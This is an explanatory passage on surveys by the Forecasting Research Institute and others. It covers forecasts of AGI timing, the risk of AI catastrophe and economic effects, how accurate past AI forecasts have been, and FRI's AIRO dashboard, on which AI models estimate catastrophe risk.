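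In the same survey, FRI asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the year is 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a middle estimate of 2047.

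FRI's headline for this result gave 2050 as the experts' "median forecast" for AGI, but that date applies only if AGI arrives this century. An expert with exactly these views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The same expert's high estimate for the year is 2065, which implies a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance by then, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

Even 40% is only a rough figure for the panel, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The table shows three imaginary panelists.

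| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Panelist B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Panelist C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' actual beliefs is 16%. This example is extreme, and the shortcut works much better if the experts who consider AGI more likely also expect it sooner, as seems natural.

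Superforecasters also expected faster progress in software than experts did. FRI asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by a test from the nonprofit evaluator METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. However, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

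### Slow and rapid futures

The two most recent surveys with published results covered AI's risks (May to June 2026) and its benefits (June to July). For many questions, panelists gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The table gives median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

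| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

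The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance of one by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' estimates don't assume a particular speed of AI progress.

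The fivefold gap for 2050 reflects more than the speed of progress. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between countries, for example, and a forecaster would take such differences into account. The comparison also uses the disputed scenarios, so even the "slow" column shows the risk under considerable progress, not the risk if AI stopped improving.

Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035, which makes the overall chance by then about 31%.

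Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

The median expert expects rapid AI progress to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades. In emerging and developing countries, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, growth would be close to 6%. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

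Few panelists expect AI to make people much more satisfied with their lives. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether they assumed slow or rapid AI progress. Panelists pointed out that the average had barely moved through the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that some expected AI to cause a "crisis in human purpose."

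## How accurate have the forecasts about AI been, and what does that say about long-range risk?

Since 2022, experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on technical tests, but their forecasts of its economic effects have been closer. Their accuracy so far is little help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust.

### The 2022 forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in FRI's 2022 tournament, the XPT, had resolved. Three of these were about how well AI would score on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table, from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the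 probability each group had given to what happened.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. These mistakes are related, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to get all four wrong.

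Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because superforecasters expected slower change in both AI and climate technology. That made them less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

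Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public whom FRI also tested. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

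### LEAP's forecasts so far

FRI does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP as a whole by early December 2026. The fullest comparison comes from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He isn't a neutral judge, because he also chose which questions to discuss and had argued publicly that AGI might well arrive by 2030. The table combines his figures with FRI's.

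| Question | Median expert's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success (METR) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
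| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The clearest miss is FrontierMath, where AI passed the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 more than four years early. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was still below the 40% that AI had reached by the end of 2025.

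The programming result looks just as bad, but the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The 14% forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The panel's forecast was too low either way, although a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

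METR's measure was at 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026. It doubled when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected almost the same. Both forecasts implied less than half an hour of further improvement in the nearly eight months left in the year.

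Part of this pattern comes from checking early. A forecast that AI's best score will reach 75% by 2030 can be proved too low as soon as a model scores higher, but it can't be proved too high until 2030 is over. The LEAP forecasts that can already be graded therefore include a larger share of underestimates than the full set eventually will. The forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were still wrong, but the effect of checking early is a reason not to assume that the panel's 2030 forecasts for driverless cars or electricity are also too low.

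### The Millennium Prize Problems

AI has now helped solve two Millennium problems. Todd dates a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, to September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If both count, the panel's 60% forecast for 2040 would get a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.64 for its 20% forecast for 2030 and 0.81 for its 10% forecast for 2027.

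The earliest forecast might not resolve that way. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and the only prize awarded so far took more than seven. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many panelists with low forecasts cited this delay, which they thought made an award by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible however good AI became. Their forecasts partly reflected how long they expected the award to take, so they are a poor guide to what these panelists believed about AI.

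Other forecasters were further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at only 5%. This miss would mean little by itself, but many other forecasts about AI were wrong in the same direction.

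### When AI would match the superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028. The median expert predicted 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to that word. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also written that the milestone wouldn't mean much. They cited the age of the human score and pointed out that many questions were about weather, sports or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. FRI also tests many systems every two weeks, and one respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

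Good Judgment's objections don't make the forecasts any better, though it is right that forecasting an early date doesn't mean being enthusiastic about AI. A panelist who thought the test favored AI had a reason to choose an earlier date, yet the median superforecaster still chose 2028. Five months after the survey was published, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several systems had probably reached parity. Parity is not a clear win, so the question may still be open. One superforecaster had expected "the last bit of improvement" to be "brutally hard for AI."

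### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He didn't know whether the 2024 speedup in AI progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the slower trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued.

Todd's other mistake was to expect scores to rise by a fixed number of points when their growth was closer to exponential. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. Adding five points every six months gives a forecast of 20% a year later, while doubling every six months gives 40%. Doubling can't last, since scores can't exceed 100% and gains usually slow before then, but the two forecasts differ greatly while scores are low. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

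Heads of AI companies, by contrast, overestimated the speed of progress, but by less than their critics expected. Todd estimates that developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. He also considers *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. These comparisons are less precise than LEAP's because executives' public statements seldom specify what would count as being right.

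### Where forecasters did better

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. They deserve some credit, since others loudly predicted upheaval. But forecasts of little change over a year or two are usually right, as FRI's no-change rule showed on the XPT questions.

Forecasts of AI use at work were also fairly close. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Economists' estimates of the starting level vary so widely that much of the gap could be due to measurement. The revenue forecast was less accurate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out to be too high.

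Forecasters outside LEAP also predicted several AI test results for 2025 well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the website AI Digest's survey of 421 forecasters. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where 1 is the level of a human expert, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

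AI Digest had recruited these people mainly through social media and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about AI's abilities than LEAP's experts. Their success suggests that people willing to extend recent trends could have predicted the progress of 2025. They did worse on questions outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annual revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

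### Does accuracy now show whom to trust on catastrophe?

FRI wanted to see whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to trust, so it divided the XPT's participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

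Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The XPT was a limited test of whether forecasting skill is related to beliefs about risk, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI. The next large set resolves in 2030 and will include more revealing questions, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

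In the XPT, experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI and also more worried about extinction. Their accuracy is limited evidence that they are right about the danger, because the resolved questions are almost entirely about the speed of progress. An estimate of catastrophe depends on how soon very capable AI arrives, but also on what happens once it does.

Suppose two people each give a 50% chance of very capable AI by 2050. One thinks such AI would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 40%. If neither sees any risk from weaker AI, their overall estimates are 1% and 20%. If both become certain that very capable AI is coming, their estimates double to 2% and 40% but still differ by a factor of twenty. LEAP's forecasts show a similarly limited effect, with the median expert's estimate for 2050 rising only from 2% overall to 5% if progress is rapid.

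What happens after capable AI arrives depends partly on governments, companies and public opinion, which people have found harder to predict than technical progress. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) illustrates this with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to AI agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Nardo concludes that a good record of predicting AI capabilities is becoming less useful as politics and economics shape more of what happens.

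The Forecasting Research Institute can make risk forecasts somewhat easier to check by splitting them into parts. In its study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that language models had certain abilities or that particular safeguards were in place. Researchers can test whether a model has one of those abilities, but how much the ability would raise the risk remains a matter of judgment.

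### AI models that forecast catastrophe

In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. The index combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The system runs every week, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO reports the median of the four.

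The table compares the launch forecasts with those LEAP's experts made in May and June, again for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the world's population.

| Outcome | AIRO | LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
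| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two, so those two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three forecasts were therefore well above those of LEAP's experts, and one was slightly below. FRI describes the two surveys' questions as similar but not identical, and the models' forecasts came about three months later, when more recent news was available.

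The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) begins its case for AIRO with ForecastBench, where AI has approached the accuracy of superforecasters. FRI treats this result as a partial reason to think that AI may now forecast as well as any other method. Models can also answer hundreds of questions and repeat the exercise every week, which would be impractical with a human panel. FRI presents AIRO as a supplement to human forecasts.

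ForecastBench has so far tested models mainly on questions that resolve within months, and nobody has shown that skill on these questions carries over to rare events decades away. AIRO also includes conditional questions, and when FRI last tested AI on questions of this kind, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. On the condition that AI progress over the next six months is faster than each model expected, the models' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 were about 1.42 times as high. That would raise the 0.47% forecast to roughly 0.67%, but there is no record of accuracy on such questions to support the adjustment.

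Waiting for the outcome will not settle the disagreement about catastrophe either, because showing which forecast is more accurate would take many comparable events, and this question covers only one. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, AIRO's 6% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0036 and the experts' 2% forecast will have a score of 0.0004. Lower scores are better, so the experts' forecast will score slightly better even if the true risk was 6%. If a catastrophe does happen, AIRO's forecast will score better, regardless of which forecast was better justified.

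Agreement among the models isn't strong evidence, because they come from two companies and have probably learned from much of the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers a much wider range of models (241) and reports an average estimate of 10.2%, with most answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. Human experts show no such consensus. The models may have found a good estimate, or they may be repeating a figure common in writing about AI risk. AIRO's models can also search the web, so they may find LEAP's published forecasts, in which case their answers would not be an independent check on the panel.

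Some of AIRO's forecasts will be easier to judge. AIRO covers smaller disasters, including epidemics and cyberattacks, which are more likely to happen often enough for FRI to compare forecasts with outcomes. These forecasts are based on economic damage as well as deaths, so an incident that causes $220 billion in damage can reach the 100,000-death level. The models also forecast AI progress. In September, their median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on March 10, 2027, was 176.
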